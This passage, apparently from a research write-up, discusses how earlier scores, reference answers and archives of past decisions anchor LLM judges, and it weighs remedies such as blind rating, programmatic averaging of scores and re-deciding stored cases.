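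The verifier's mistakes matter most when the archive is good. When the archive had no errors, re-deciding its cases changed 22% to 30% of DeepSeek's verdicts, compared with 15% when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was clear for only one of the four versions. DeepSeek had also earlier confirmed many of the archive's "correct" decisions, which may have made it look like a better verifier than it is.

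In the last row of the table, the model sees no decisions, so wrong ones can't influence it. The comparison is with an archive of correct decisions, and the 16.7 points probably come from losing the guidance those decisions gave. Hiding the decisions also leaves the contrast effect of the facts in place.

### Matching the remedy to the anchor

An earlier score or label is the easiest anchor to remove, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving it out whenever the workflow allows. If it has to stay in the prompt, adding a warning takes little effort and seems worthwhile for labels, but a numerical threshold needs a separate check.

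Removing an earlier score from the prompt discards useful information if the earlier judge was accurate. In the experiment by Preiss and Yang, showing the experts' scores made every judge more accurate. One untested alternative is to collect an independent score and have a program average it with the earlier one, giving more weight to the more reliable judge. The average could also include real users' votes. The judge would then never see the earlier score, and the developer would decide how much it counts.

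Rating blind before revealing the context is a similar idea that also needs testing. The judge would score the response alone, then see the earlier score or discussion and either keep or revise its own score. The program would have to store the blind score, because a judge can still be swayed after rating blind. In *Jagged Judges*, judges gave their verdict first but often changed it when three reviewers disagreed. If the blind and later scores differed greatly, the program could send the case to a person.

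The right remedy for anchoring on a reference answer depends on the judge's task. A judge that checks whether responses agree with the reference should get the stricter instruction, and chain of thought if errors in the references are likely to be believable. For a judge that checks whether responses are true, the best protection is to have someone check the references beforehand, use references that would earn full marks, and tell the judge how to compare a response with them, as RefEval does. Letting the judge report a suspected error in the reference separately from its verdict would also make sense, though none of these tests included that option. Dropping the reference would usually do more harm than good, at least for questions with one right answer.

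It makes sense to judge unrelated items in separate conversations, although screening in batches gave a better F2 score in one literature review. Earlier turns of the same conversation often need to stay in the context because they are part of what the judge has to assess.

Past cases are the hardest thing to leave out of the prompt. On the requests that simple arithmetic could settle, DeepSeek was about 14 points more accurate with correctly decided cases in the prompt than without any. Past cases also help a company treat similar customers alike. Re-deciding the stored cases looks most useful when the archive contains many errors, particularly in the cases the search retrieves most often. If the archive has few errors, it may be better to leave it unchanged.
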